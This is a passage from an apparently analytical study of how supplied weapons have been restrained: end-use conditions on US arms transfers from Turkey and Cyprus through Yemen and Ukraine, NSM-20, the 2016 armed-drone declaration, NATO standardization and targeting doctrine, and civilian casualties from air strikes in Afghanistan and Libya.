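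If the United States withdrew its remaining bombs, the restraint that comes from locks would go with them, because a PAL controls only the weapon it is built into. Locks have probably been the most dependable restraint in the arrangement. Restraint that rests on bargains would survive only in part. Allied governments would still have the treaty they signed, but they would have lost much of their reason for signing it. An ally that stayed non-nuclear in exchange for protection, as West Germany did for most of the Cold War on Gerzhoy's account, would have reason to reconsider the terms.

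After eighty years, the allies share some beliefs that would remain without the locks and bargains. The clearest example is Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons, which began under pressure, won support at home, and outlasted the conditions that produced it. The allies also seem to have formed a habit of consultation. In 1950 American officials scrambled to bury Truman's promise to consult, whereas in 2026 the allies meet routinely, although no one has ever had to keep that promise in a war. Allied airmen and American custodians also enforced rules on each other, which are the part historians know least about. All of these norms developed over decades, alongside the locks and bargains, and mostly concern who may hold or release a weapon. Nuclear sharing produced very little agreement about whom it is acceptable to hit with one, beyond each ally's wish not to be hit itself.

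## Conditions on the use of supplied weapons, 1949–2026

Conventional weapons rarely have built-in locks to prevent unauthorized use. When the United States sends an ally bombs or aircraft, it relies mostly on end-use conditions, which the ally accepts in writing, and on the threat to stop supplies if the ally breaks them. Several of these conditions have been tested in war, unlike NATO's nuclear guidelines.

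### The promise and the penalty

The United States began supplying arms to the new NATO under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949. Before sending any equipment, the president had to agree with each recipient on the purposes of the aid, and the recipient had to promise not to pass it on without American consent. Countries outside NATO signed similar agreements. Israel's dates from July 1952 and limits the use of American equipment to internal security, legitimate self-defence, the defence of its region and UN collective security. The clause appears in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 survey, *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*.

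The Arms Export Control Act, which took its present name in 1976, has much the same list of permitted purposes. Neither the act nor Israel's agreement defines "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense", so the president or Congress has to decide in each case what the words mean. The list also covers only why a country fights, not how. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that neither this act nor the Foreign Assistance Act, the companion law on aid, explicitly requires recipients to follow international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. A country that is plainly defending itself could bomb a crowded market and still argue that it used its American bombs for a permitted purpose.

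If the president learns that a recipient "may" have committed a substantial violation, he must promptly tell Congress, but he need not decide whether it did. If he then finds in writing that the violation occurred, or Congress finds so by joint resolution, the recipient loses American credits, sales and deliveries. The president can veto the resolution. If the finding is his own, he can let cash sales and earlier orders continue by certifying that a cutoff would hurt American security. No president or Congress made such a finding from 1976 to 2012.

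Presidents have preferred to suspend sales, which they can do without accusing the buyer of wrongdoing. Every government-to-government sales contract allows the United States to suspend it when the national interest requires. After Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, the Ford administration held up new orders until the following July, but equipment that Indonesia had already ordered kept arriving.

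### Where a weapon is and how it was used

The act also requires the president to monitor what happens to American weapons after they are supplied. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers sales by companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* explains. Both are supposed to give reasonable assurance that recipients follow the rules on use as well as those on security and resale.

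In practice, monitoring is mostly stocktaking. Inspectors visit depots, and for sensitive items such as portable anti-aircraft missiles they check serial numbers and door locks. These checks can reveal that a missile is missing, but not what the other missiles hit. Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they had no mechanism for tracking how foreign partners use what they buy, according to GAO's *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022). They added that partners are sovereign states and don't always share such information.

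Targeting software could in principle do better, because it can log every recommendation and every approval, which no bomb does. Someone at the supplier would still need the recipient's permission to read the log. (AI companies also set terms of use for their models, a form of end-use condition with a private supplier.)

### Turkey and Cyprus, 1964–1978

The United States supplied Turkey with arms under a 1947 agreement that required American consent to use them for anything other than their intended purpose. In June 1964, while Greek and Turkish Cypriots were fighting each other, Turkey prepared to land troops on Cyprus. President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that using the arms there required American consent under the agreement and that he did not give it. Turkey called off the landing.

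Nobody knows how much of that was due to the arms condition alone. Johnson also warned in his letter that NATO might not defend Turkey if a landing brought in the Soviet Union, a far worse threat than a shortage of spare parts. Turkey also had few landing craft in 1964 and spent part of the next decade building more.

In July 1974, after the Greek junta's coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island with American equipment. It claimed a right to intervene under the treaty that had made Cyprus independent. The US administration suspended new credits and major new sales from late July to mid-October but kept selling spare parts. It disagreed with Congress over whether Turkey had substantially violated the 1947 agreement, and Congress voted for an embargo. President Gerald Ford delayed the embargo with two waivers. It took effect on 10 December 1974, lapsed on 30 December and resumed on 5 February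 1975. Congress relaxed it that October, and President Jimmy Carter ended it in September 1978.

The embargo is the most severe penalty the United States has imposed on an ally for misusing its weapons, and it did not make Turkey withdraw from Cyprus. Eight days after the embargo resumed in February 1975, the Turkish Cypriot leadership proclaimed a separate federated state in the north. That July, when the House of Representatives refused to lift the embargo, Turkey halted American operations at most of the bases on its soil, including stations that monitored Soviet missile tests. Carter ended the embargo even though Turkey had not withdrawn, and Turkish troops are still on the island in 2026.

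Turkey also began to reduce its dependence. In 1975, a foundation tied to its armed forces set up Aselsan, now the country's largest defence electronics company. Britain had responded similarly when the United States cut it off from nuclear research. An embargo may hurt a recipient most in its first years, before local factories and other sellers fill the gap, and Turkey waited out those years.

### Israel and cluster munitions, 1978–2026

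A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill people who find them years later. Israel's promises about American cluster munitions were much more specific than its agreement of 1952. According to later press accounts, Israel secretly agreed in 1976 and 1978 to use them only in self-defence, against fortified military targets, and only if two or more Arab states attacked it. In form, these promises are close to a norm restricting how weapons are used.

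The Carter administration reported in April 1978 and again in August 1979 that Israel's actions in Lebanon "may" have broken the 1952 agreement, and did nothing further either time. In the summer of 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon and besieged Beirut. On 15 July the Reagan administration reported another possible violation, mainly because of evidence that Israel had dropped American cluster bombs on civilian areas. Four days later the administration announced a ban on new exports of cluster bombs to Israel, which lasted until November 1988.

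This was a long penalty by American standards. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the same administration held back sixteen fighter aircraft and released them all by late August. But the cluster-bomb ban covered only one type of weapon within a much larger supply of arms, and Israel developed its own cluster munitions.

In the summer of 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. It fired American and Israeli-made cluster munitions across southern Lebanon on a far larger scale than in 1982. UN officials estimated that up to a million unexploded bomblets remained and that about 90% of the strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was close. In January 2007 the State Department told Congress that Israel "may" have violated its agreements, but no public penalty followed. Israel's military prosecutors closed their own inquiry that December without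 charges, concluding that the use was lawful and necessary.

According to Israeli press reports, the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, said that some units had fired cluster munitions against his orders. This was one faint sign of a norm. If the reports are right, the army had some rule of its own, though it did not stop those units, and its commander thought the breach needed explaining.

Congress responded by changing the condition for every buyer. From December 2007 it allowed transfers of cluster munitions only if at least 99 per cent of the bomblets would explode and the buyer agreed to use them only against clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. Hardly any American stocks met the 99 per cent standard. Most NATO members soon joined a treaty that bans the weapons outright, but Israel and the United States did not. In November 2025 the *Guardian* reported that photographs of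 remnants from the 2024 fighting in Lebanon pointed to new Israeli-made cluster munitions, which no American end-use condition covered.

A separate rule, the Leahy law, bars American aid to any foreign unit if there is credible information that it has committed gross violations of human rights. McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, reveals that a State Department inspector general's report found a backlog of more than twelve years in reviewing such allegations against Israeli units. Blaha (2026), in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception”*, argues that the department has in effect exempted Israel from the law, and a delay that long would have much the same result as an exemption, regardless of intent.

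### Saudi air operations in Yemen, 2015–2026

Saudi Arabia has no defence treaty with the United States, but it depends heavily on American aircraft, bombs and maintenance. In 2015 it led a coalition into Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, a movement that Iran supports. From then until 2021 the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), nearly all of it sales.

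UN investigators published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition air strikes that killed or injured civilians, including people at weddings and funerals and in hospitals. In a 2022 letter from Senator Warren's office, American senators cited reports that coalition forces had used American-made weapons in several such strikes, including the 2018 bombing of a school bus that killed forty children.

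Pentagon policy tells its officials abroad to report any sign that a recipient is using American weapons against anything but legitimate military targets. When GAO asked for their reports on Yemen, they had submitted none. The State Department, which investigates suspected violations, could not show that it had examined any strike as a possible misuse of American arms. Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials at both thought that harm to civilians would not necessarily count. Staff at the American mission that handles most Saudi purchases did not track whether Saudi Arabia used the equipment in Yemen, and generally did not consider how the country had used equipment in the past when they prepared new sales.

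The same American officials did investigate whether buyers had lost weapons or passed them on, although they had no procedure for asking about a bomb that hit a bus. They formally checked whether the UAE had handed American armoured vehicles to Yemeni partners without permission, and whether Saudi forces had lost control of two anti-tank missiles they had dropped by parachute in 2015.

Lewis (2019) had identified this gap three years earlier in *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, and GAO drew on that work. Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S.-Made Weapons in Yemen* notes that the department must tell Congress promptly when it receives information about unauthorized use, but had no internal procedure for finding such information. According to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022), the State Department rejected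 GAO's overall conclusion and supplied documents to show that it had exercised oversight. GAO read the documents and did not change its conclusion.

American advisers also tried to teach restraint. From 2018, US Air Force officers held quarterly seminars for the Saudis on choosing targets, investigating casualties and the law of war. A Pentagon assessment covering the period to February 2019 found "clear and substantial progress", and officials later described Saudi operators as more patient before a strike. A former State Department adviser who worked with the Saudi military said he had seen only temporary improvements.

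He thought the training had focused on the wrong kind of targeting. Air forces plan some strikes days ahead, with time to check the target and its surroundings (deliberate targeting), and improvise others within hours against targets that have just appeared (dynamic targeting). He said that dynamic strikes caused the vast majority of civilian casualties from coalition attacks in Yemen, and that the Pentagon mostly taught deliberate targeting. The Americans had no access to the Saudi cell that ran dynamic strikes, so they could not see whether any of the training reached it.

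The coalition set up an investigative body with American help. By March 2021 the body had completed 219 inquiries in about a year and a half and had presented 48 of them to the press. It held the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight and for damage to civilian property in four. UN investigators objected that it kept blaming "technical error" without any visible change in how the coalition chose targets. The body's explanations were some progress, but it is hard to find evidence that it prevented many strikes.

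US penalties against Saudi Arabia changed from one administration to the next. Barack Obama's administration blocked a sale of bomb guidance kits in December 2016, and Donald Trump's approved it the next year. In February 2021 Joe Biden announced that the United States would end its support for offensive operations in Yemen, and the State Department paused two munitions sales. The department still approved air-to-air missiles that November as defensive weapons, although officials had no definition of "offensive" or "defensive". The Biden administration resumed sales of offensive weapons in August 2024, more than two years into a truce. In September 2026 the State Department approved a proposed sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia (Arab Center Washington DC, *Washington Policy Weekly*, 2026).

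The State Department adopted guidance in August 2023 on how to respond to reports that American weapons had harmed civilians. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to set reporting rules and fully assess its training, but GAO still lists both as open. In March 2026 Pentagon officials said they had needed to shift priorities.

### Ukraine's assurances, 2022–2025

Ukraine depended on American weapons more heavily than any earlier recipient, because it was fighting for survival. In June 2022 the United States promised it HIMARS, a mobile rocket launcher, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Ukraine had given assurances that it would not fire the rockets at targets on Russian territory. In December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American technicians had also secretly altered the launchers so that they could not fire the longest-range missiles.

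The limit was meant to keep the United States out of a war with Russia. Ukraine seems to have observed it for long-range missiles for more than two years, to the detriment of its own defence, because it was not free to hit the bases Russian aircraft were using. Compliance was looser with other equipment. In May 2023 Russian fighters opposed to the Kremlin crossed from Ukraine into Russia's Belgorod region with some American-made armoured vehicles, and Washington complained.

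Biden relaxed the rule in stages. In May 2024 he allowed Ukraine to fire shorter-range American rockets across the border near Kharkiv, where Russia was attacking. In November he approved strikes inside Russia with ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Ukraine fired some at an arsenal in the Bryansk region about two days later. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Pentagon review procedure blocked further ATACMS strikes on Russia for several months in 2025. Ukraine announced another such strike that November.

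Ukraine obeyed the American rule against firing American missiles into Russia while it needed the missiles, and dropped the rule as soon as Washington allowed. It had never accepted that striking inside Russia was wrong, and throughout this period it hit Russian airfields and refineries with drones it had built itself. The American condition limited how Ukraine used American missiles but had little effect on Ukrainian strategy as a whole.

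When President Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells in July 2023, he had to waive a standard that Congress had set after the 2006 Lebanon war, which required at least 99 per cent of the submunitions in exported cluster weapons to explode. Ukraine gave written assurances, which its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, listed publicly: Ukraine would not fire the shells into Russia or use them in cities, would record where it used them, would clear those areas first after the war, and would report to its partners.

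These terms are unusually good. Nobody had a record of each strike for Yemen, and such a record should help the people who later clear the fields. But the records are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with what Ukrainian gunners did. Ukraine also had its own strong reasons for care, because most of the shells would fall on land its citizens hoped to return to. Human Rights Watch nevertheless found that Ukrainian cluster rockets had killed civilians around Izium in 2022, when Russia held the town and before any American cluster shells arrived.

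### Assurances from everyone, 2024–2026

In February 2024 Biden extended written assurances to nearly every government that received American-funded weapons. The White House's *Safeguards and Accountability With Respect to Transferred Defense Articles and Defense Services* (2024), known as NSM-20, filled the gap in the arms statutes by requiring recipients to promise to use the weapons in line with international humanitarian law. Recipients also had to promise not to obstruct American humanitarian aid in the war zone. Deliveries would pause if a country at war did not sign within 45 days, or any other country within 180. If an assurance came into doubt, the administration could respond with measures ranging from asking for a new one to suspending transfers. It also had to report to Congress on credible allegations of unlawful use.

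The memorandum had large exceptions. It left out air defence and non-lethal equipment, and it allowed waivers in extraordinary circumstances. It covered only weapons that American taxpayers paid for, so it mostly did not apply to rich customers such as Saudi Arabia, which pay for their own.

Israel gave its assurances on 20 March 2024, according to The Jewish Press (2025). The main test came in May, when the administration found in its first report that Israel might have violated humanitarian law in Gaza. Officials could not tie American weapons to specific violations in the chaos of the war, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post. Transfers continued, but that same week Biden confirmed that he had held back a shipment of heavy bombs over Israel's plans to attack the city of Rafah. He imposed this penalty, the only one that spring, through the older power to suspend a delivery,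 and the new assurances played no formal part in it.

Trump's national security adviser, Michael Waltz, repealed NSM-20 on 21 February 2025, a few months before the administration would have had to make its own assessment of Israel's conduct. Three weeks later, Trump withdrew Biden's general policy on arms transfers. *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy* (Shetty, 2025) notes that observers disagree about whether either document had changed any decisions. In April, an order published in the Federal Register reinstated Trump's 2018 policy. Biden's policy required officials to refuse a sale if the buyer would more likely than not use the weapons for atrocities or serious violations of the law of war, whereas the 2018 policy forbids a sale only if officials know that the buyer will.

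The statutes are still in force in 2026, including the list of permitted purposes, the Leahy law and the duty to monitor, but the executive branch now gives arms sales a different purpose. The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, an order of 6 February 2026, treats them as a way to expand American factories. It calls for a sales catalogue and more promotion abroad, and it directs departments to set clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. Under the order, monitoring is meant to ensure compliance with American requirements and reduce the risk of diversion, which again means knowing where a weapon is.

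The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), presents the changes to monitoring as a way to reduce delay and bureaucracy. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* expects them mostly to reduce regulation. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026) reports that the White House said in August that it meant to simplify export controls on arms for allies, so further easing may follow.

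The repeal of NSM-20 was an opportunity to learn whether any recipients had internalized the rule they had just promised to follow, but it also ended the reports that might have shown whether they had.

### The armed-drone declaration of 2016

The closest precedent for the declarations on military AI is a one-page statement on armed drones. The State Department published it on 5 October 2016 with the support of forty-four other governments. Defense News' *White House Rolls Out Armed Drone Declaration* traced its five principles to a policy the United States adopted in 2015 for its own drone exports.

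The joint declaration omitted much of the 2015 American policy on drone exports, and governments could sign it without changing anything. The American policy required buyers to agree to use the drones lawfully and not to turn them on their own populations. The declaration, reprinted in CNAS's *Joint Declaration* (2016), recognises that international law applies to armed drones and that responsible export and voluntary transparency are important. It says that exports should take account of the buyer's record in keeping its international commitments, and that nothing in the text should undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, selling or buying drones.

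Twenty of NATO's twenty-eight members were among the first forty-five signatories. VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones* reported at the time that France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China had not signed. Turkey had not signed either. The list reached forty-eight by the end of the month, according to Jensen's *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (2016), and later fifty-three, but China and Israel, two of the most important suppliers, still did not sign.

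American officials described the declaration as a first step. According to AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016), the signatories and other interested states would meet from the spring of 2017 to work out specific standards. That September, Amnesty International and other groups urged them to write down clear commitments "and not just principles", and to create a process for reviewing whether states kept them. Some talks took place, but no agreed standards have appeared in public. Meanwhile, the United States loosened its own rules on drone exports in 2018 and 2020.

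Buyers, including some that had signed the declaration, turned to suppliers other than the United States. Ukraine and Poland bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, and Serbia and Nigeria bought Chinese ones. China also sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Iraq while the United States was refusing to sell them to several Arab partners. In 2016, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg predicted on the website Lawfare that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones or change how states used them, and might harm American exports. He was right that it would do little to slow the spread. The harm to exports probably came more from older American limits on selling large drones than from the declaration.

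The declaration's effect on use is harder to judge because it contains so few standards to measure conduct against. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone struck a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri and killed at least eighty-five people. The army called the strike a mistake. Nigeria had signed the declaration, but no one could accuse it of breaking a promise to check targets or investigate errors, because the text contained no such promise.

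### Dependence and friendship

Defenders of end-use conditions argue that the conditions work as long as the recipient cannot get comparable weapons elsewhere. Their best evidence is Ukraine's restraint with American missiles, and Turkey's restraint in 1964 gives some support. Critics reply that suppliers rarely enforce conditions on their friends. These critics can cite Yemen, Lebanon in 2006 and decades without a formal finding of violation.

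A recipient's dependence is not enough to make a supplier enforce its conditions. Saudi Arabia could hardly have kept its air force flying without American maintenance, yet the United States did not use that leverage to find out what the aircraft were bombing. Suppliers also depend on recipients. The United States relied on the listening posts in Turkey, and on Saudi Arabia for oil, money and help in containing Iran. A penalty is easiest to impose when it does the supplier little harm. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel, which buys only a small share of its weapons from Britain, and largely exempted British-made parts for the F-35.

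The purpose of the condition seems to matter even more. A Ukrainian missile landing in Russia might have drawn Americans into a war, and the strike would have been public knowledge within hours. Washington cared about the rule against such strikes, monitored compliance closely and altered launchers to enforce it. The rules that protected Lebanese and Yemeni civilians did not protect Americans, and proving a breach meant matching bomb fragments to delivery records and finding out what the pilot had known. Breaches of a rule requiring careful use of targeting software would also be hard to prove, because outsiders cannot tell a hurried approval from a careful one.

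The public record may make conditions look less effective than they are. Breaches make news, but few people learn of it when an ally drops a plan because Washington would object. The public knows about Johnson's 1964 warning largely because a Turkish newspaper printed his letter two years later, and there may be similar cases that were never reported.

They would still be evidence of leverage, not of a norm that would last after the supplier lost interest in it. Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia almost as soon as Washington allowed it, and Israel used cluster munitions again after the American ban ended. The most likely exception is Ukraine's promise to keep cluster shells out of cities and record where they fall. Washington no longer requires general assurances of that kind, but Ukraine's army has reason to keep the promise anyway, because Ukrainians will have to live and farm among unexploded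 bomblets.

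## NATO standardization, 1951–2021: common procedures and common restraint

NATO members write standards together so that all of them will do something the same way, whereas an end-use condition binds one buyer to one seller. The alliance opened a standardization agency in London in January 1951. By about November 2020, NATO's public database listed 1,054 covering documents, which record what members have agreed or recommended. Nearly all of them deal with practical matters, such as refuelling aircraft in flight or calculating how much weight a bridge can carry, but a handful deal with how soldiers should learn the laws of war and how staffs should choose targets.

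### How a STANAG is made

A STANAG, or standardization agreement, is a short document in which member states agree to implement a standard. NATO usually publishes the standard itself separately. NATO (2022) sets out the procedure in directive AAP-03. Anyone with an interest can propose a standard. The allies say whether they need it and can spare the experts, and a working group then circulates drafts until its members agree. A senior committee approves the final draft, gives governments a deadline, and decides how much support the standard needs before NATO issues it.

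Each government works out what the standard would mean for its equipment, courses, software and national rules, then sends a formal reply. It can ratify and implement the standard immediately or later, with or without reservations, or it can refuse to ratify or decline to take part. If enough governments have ratified and nobody has objected, NATO's standardization office allows ten working days for final objections and then issues the standard.

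No parliament needs to vote to ratify a STANAG, and in France officials sign on behalf of the armed forces minister. Myriounis (2018) of the Greek general staff explains in *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* that a reservation names the part of the standard that a country will not carry out, or will carry out only in part. A country can therefore ratify a STANAG and openly exempt itself from the standard's most important paragraph.

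Ratifying a standard, even without reservations, only states an intention. A country implements the standard later, when it writes the procedure into its own doctrine, teaches it and practises it in exercises. The NATO directive suggests several questions for governments to ask themselves at this stage, including whether they apply the standard only in multinational operations. This question is awkward when the standard carries restraint, because an air force that checks for civilians only when operating with allies is being courteous to them and hasn't adopted the norm itself.

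France grades its own progress in implementing STANAGs on four levels, from recording a standard in a database to testing it in an operational evaluation. *National Perspective on the Implementation of STANAG* (2018), a briefing by the French standardization agency, the Centre de Normalisation de Défense, criticizes STANAGs for often lacking useful guidance on implementation and rarely including a way to measure compliance.

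Figures on what members implemented are scarce. NATO (2020) counted the allies that had reported implementing each of eleven joint publications. The numbers ranged from five, for oceanographic support, to fourteen, for deploying forces, with a median of nine out of about thirty allies. Because the counts rely on self-reporting, they omit any ally that implemented a standard without reporting it and include any that overstated its implementation. None of the eleven publications covers targeting or training in the law of war. Between four and eleven allies missed more than half of the 2018 meetings of each of the six boards that oversee military standards. *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the allies still could not fully measure how well their forces work together.

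### What happened to the shells

NATO has not fully standardized even artillery ammunition, which ought to be an easy case. The allies want to be able to fire each other's 155 mm shells, they have a standard for it, and a gunner can see when it fails. But fourteen members reserved the right to deviate from that standard, according to Deccan Herald's October 2024 report *NATO to make fresh push for common arms standards*. The shells still fit every howitzer, but a crew that doesn't enter the right specification can miss by 50 or 60 metres. NATO had neglected the firing tables, which supply those specifications, since the Cold War.

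Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo* recounts that five large members signed a separate memorandum on 155 mm guns and shells in 2009. NATO announced at the Ankara summit that nine others had agreed in July 2026 to develop a prototype of a generic NATO round (NATO 2026). The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes a survey that found the main obstacle to members using one another's ammunition was procedural. Most had ratified the technical standards, but their national policies often still prohibited it.

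Standards for restraint go through the same NATO process as standards for shells, but there is less evidence of whether they worked. When a shell lands sixty metres off target, the failure is visible and gunners complain about it.

### The standards that carry restraint

NATO has a separate agreement on training in the law of armed conflict, STANAG 2449, whose first edition dates from 2004. NATO formed a group in 2008 to update it (Hegedüs, 2016, *Legal Working Group meeting in Budapest*). *STANAG 2449* (NATO, 2012) aims at "a minimum standard of training", and the accompanying manual (NATO, 2013) has separate programmes for all personnel, non-commissioned officers, officers and specialists. According to *Law of Armed Conflict NATO Training Group Task Group Update*, countries can use the agreement as a guideline and as a basis for assessing their own programmes, which leaves the assessment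 largely up to them.

Rules of engagement, the orders that define when military units may use force, come from a different document. Lin (2014), in *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement*, dates that document to June 2003 and notes that it respects the systems of national forces. It is a catalogue from which the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, picks the rules for each operation. The Council can change them later. A member may give its own troops stricter rules but not looser ones. The exception is self-defence, which is governed by national law and defined differently by different countries.

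NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, tells a headquarters how to get from a war aim to a particular strike. NATO registered national acceptance of it in May 2008, under STANAG 2524, and issued new editions in 2016 and 2021. One sentence in the 2016 edition is very close to a use-restraint norm. If two targets would bring a similar military advantage, staff should choose the one with the least risk of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. The United States accepted a duty under the law of war to minimize the risk to civilians but rejected this wording, stating in the edition's front matter that it "does not subscribe to the language as drafted".

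The sentence closely resembles a rule in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most NATO members have ratified and the United States has not. The United States, which has by far the most bombs of any ally, had exempted itself from the clause. Most of the other allies already had a treaty duty to do roughly what the clause requires, so their acceptance of it looks a good deal like a selection effect.

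### One strike through the doctrine

Suppose NATO is fighting an air war and its staff want to destroy a radio mast on the roof of an apartment block. The doctrine divides the work into six phases, as follows.

1. Governments and commanders set the aims. NATO describes a chain in which the North Atlantic Council authorises action, a strategic commander directs it and a joint force commander carries it out. The council can rule out whole categories of target here, such as power stations.
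2. Analysts develop the target. They establish who uses the mast and for what, and check the block against a list of places that nobody may strike. A legal adviser asks whether the mast is a military objective at all.
3. Planners match a weapon to it and estimate the collateral damage. They might propose a smaller bomb, or an hour when most residents are at work.
4. The commander decides. If the estimate of civilian deaths is above a set limit, the decision goes to someone more senior. The headquarters then assigns the strike to a country's aircraft, say Denmark's.
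5. The Danes plan the mission and fly it. The pilot has to break off if the scene no longer matches the plan.
6. Analysts assess the results, including whether to strike again.

Restraint applies at every phase, most of all at the second and third. National law applies mainly at the fourth, when a Danish officer at the headquarters, known informally as the red card holder, checks the strike against Danish law and instructions and can refuse it. A refusal keeps Danish aircraft out of the strike, but the headquarters can still offer it to another ally whose rules allow it. Within the limits of the common rules of engagement, the protection of the people in the apartment block therefore depends largely on the rules of the least restrictive ally with an available aircraft.

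This procedure also takes time and doesn't cover everything. According to its scope note, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) does not apply to close combat or restrict self-defence. A patrol under fire that calls for an air strike is therefore mostly outside the procedure, an exception that mattered greatly in Afghanistan.

### Afghanistan, 2006–2014

NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan from August 2003 to the end of 2014. At its height, around fifty countries contributed troops. Many of them imposed national caveats, which were limits on what their own soldiers could do, such as bans on leaving a particular region or operating at night. Counts of these caveats ranged from about fifty to more than a hundred.

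Commanders disliked caveats, but some of them imposed real restraint. In 2008 *Der Spiegel* reported that German special forces had got close to a Taliban commander, whom they held responsible for a bombing that killed dozens of people, and let him get away. Germany did not then allow its soldiers to kill someone who was neither attacking nor about to attack. Restraint that gives up a military advantage is good evidence of a norm, or at least of a strict national order. But this restraint came from politics in Berlin, and most of Germany's allies saw it as a nuisance to be negotiated away. Germany loosened the rule in 2009.

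Meanwhile, air strikes were killing many civilians. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2008 that few of these deaths came from strikes planned in advance. Most came from strikes that troops in contact with the enemy had called in at short notice, so checks for civilians were hasty or absent. The same was later true of coalition strikes in Yemen.

On 22 August 2008 an American strike hit the village of Azizabad. The UN said it killed about ninety civilians. American officers first admitted to a handful and later to thirty-three. President Hamid Karzai, who had protested against such strikes for years, was furious. In the same period ISAF set up a civilian-casualty tracking cell, which collected reports from every contingent so that headquarters could see patterns. Until then ISAF had no single record to compare with the claims of the UN, the Afghan government or the Taliban.

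Three American generals who commanded ISAF then issued a series of orders known as tactical directives.

- David McKiernan, in September and December 2008, told troops to use force in proportion and to favour alternatives to bombing houses.
- Stanley McChrystal, in July 2009, told leaders at every level to limit air strikes on residential compounds, and warned that a force could win its battles and lose the war by alienating the people.
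- David Petraeus, in August 2010, required the commander approving a strike to establish first that no civilians were present, with exceptions tied to the risk to troops. He also stopped subordinates from adding restrictions of their own without permission.

The UN mission in Afghanistan published yearly counts of civilians killed by pro-government forces. The counts combine deaths caused by international and Afghan troops, but international forces carried out nearly all the air strikes.

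| Year | Civilians killed by pro-government forces | Of these, killed by air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes in Afghanistan fell by more than two thirds between 2008 and 2010, while the number of ISAF troops more than doubled. A drop in bombing cannot explain the fall, because aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in 2008 and about 5,100 in 2010, according to US Air Force figures. Civilian deaths per hundred weapons fell from roughly eleven to three.

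The evidence that ISAF's standards reduced deaths is weak. The UN's count of deaths rose from 629 in 2007 to 828 in 2008, even though the law-of-war training agreement had been in force since 2004 and the targeting doctrine since May 2008. Doctrine takes years to reach pilots, so the timing alone proves little. More importantly, most of the deaths came from strikes called in by troops under fire, where the targeting procedure barely applied. The directives did apply to those strikes, and deaths from them fell fastest.

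So the restraint probably came mostly from the commanders' orders, which they issued under political pressure. The standards may also have helped, because officers from dozens of countries could carry out a new order on collateral damage quickly if they already estimated it by similar methods, but nobody seems to have measured this. The chain of command mattered more than alliance membership, since the directives also covered troops from Australia and Sweden, neither of which was in NATO at the time.

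McChrystal's directive failed to prevent an airstrike near Kunduz two months later. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, had American jets bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked, where a crowd had gathered to take the fuel. The pilots suggested flying low first to scatter the people, but Klein refused. His team had falsely told the pilots that friendly troops were in contact with the enemy, which made a quick strike permissible. Germany later made payments for ninety-one dead. Klein's army had some of the strictest caveats in Afghanistan, but borrowed American aircraft and the exception for troops in danger let him do what German jets could not have done.

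### Did the restraint last?

McChrystal's reasoning was practical, because he believed that killing civilians created more insurgents. Many soldiers resented the directives and said the rules restricted them too much. Their complaints suggest that they obeyed the rules without believing in them, although some may well have come to believe in them later.

In 2017, after a smaller mission had replaced ISAF, the US government loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, which tested whether restraint had depended on the earlier order. The UN attributed about 560 civilian deaths to international forces in 2019, mostly from air strikes, in a year when American aircraft released about 7,400 weapons. The rate had risen back to more than seven deaths per hundred weapons. It was still below the 2008 rate, so some of the restraint may have lasted. But much of the improvement was lost when the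 order ended, as one would expect if the order had caused it. Only American aircraft were still carrying out the international strikes, so the figures are weak evidence of whether other allies had internalized the restraint.

Libya in 2011 is better evidence of how the allies behaved, because eight countries flew strikes there under NATO command while ISAF was still operating. A UN commission examined twenty of the strikes and found that five had killed sixty civilians in total. It also found that NATO had been determined to avoid civilian casualties, and the toll it found was low for a campaign that dropped more than seven thousand bombs. NATO carried over from Afghanistan the care taken before a strike, but not the practice of counting the dead. It set up nothing like ISAF's tracking cell and did not investigate on the ground afterwards.

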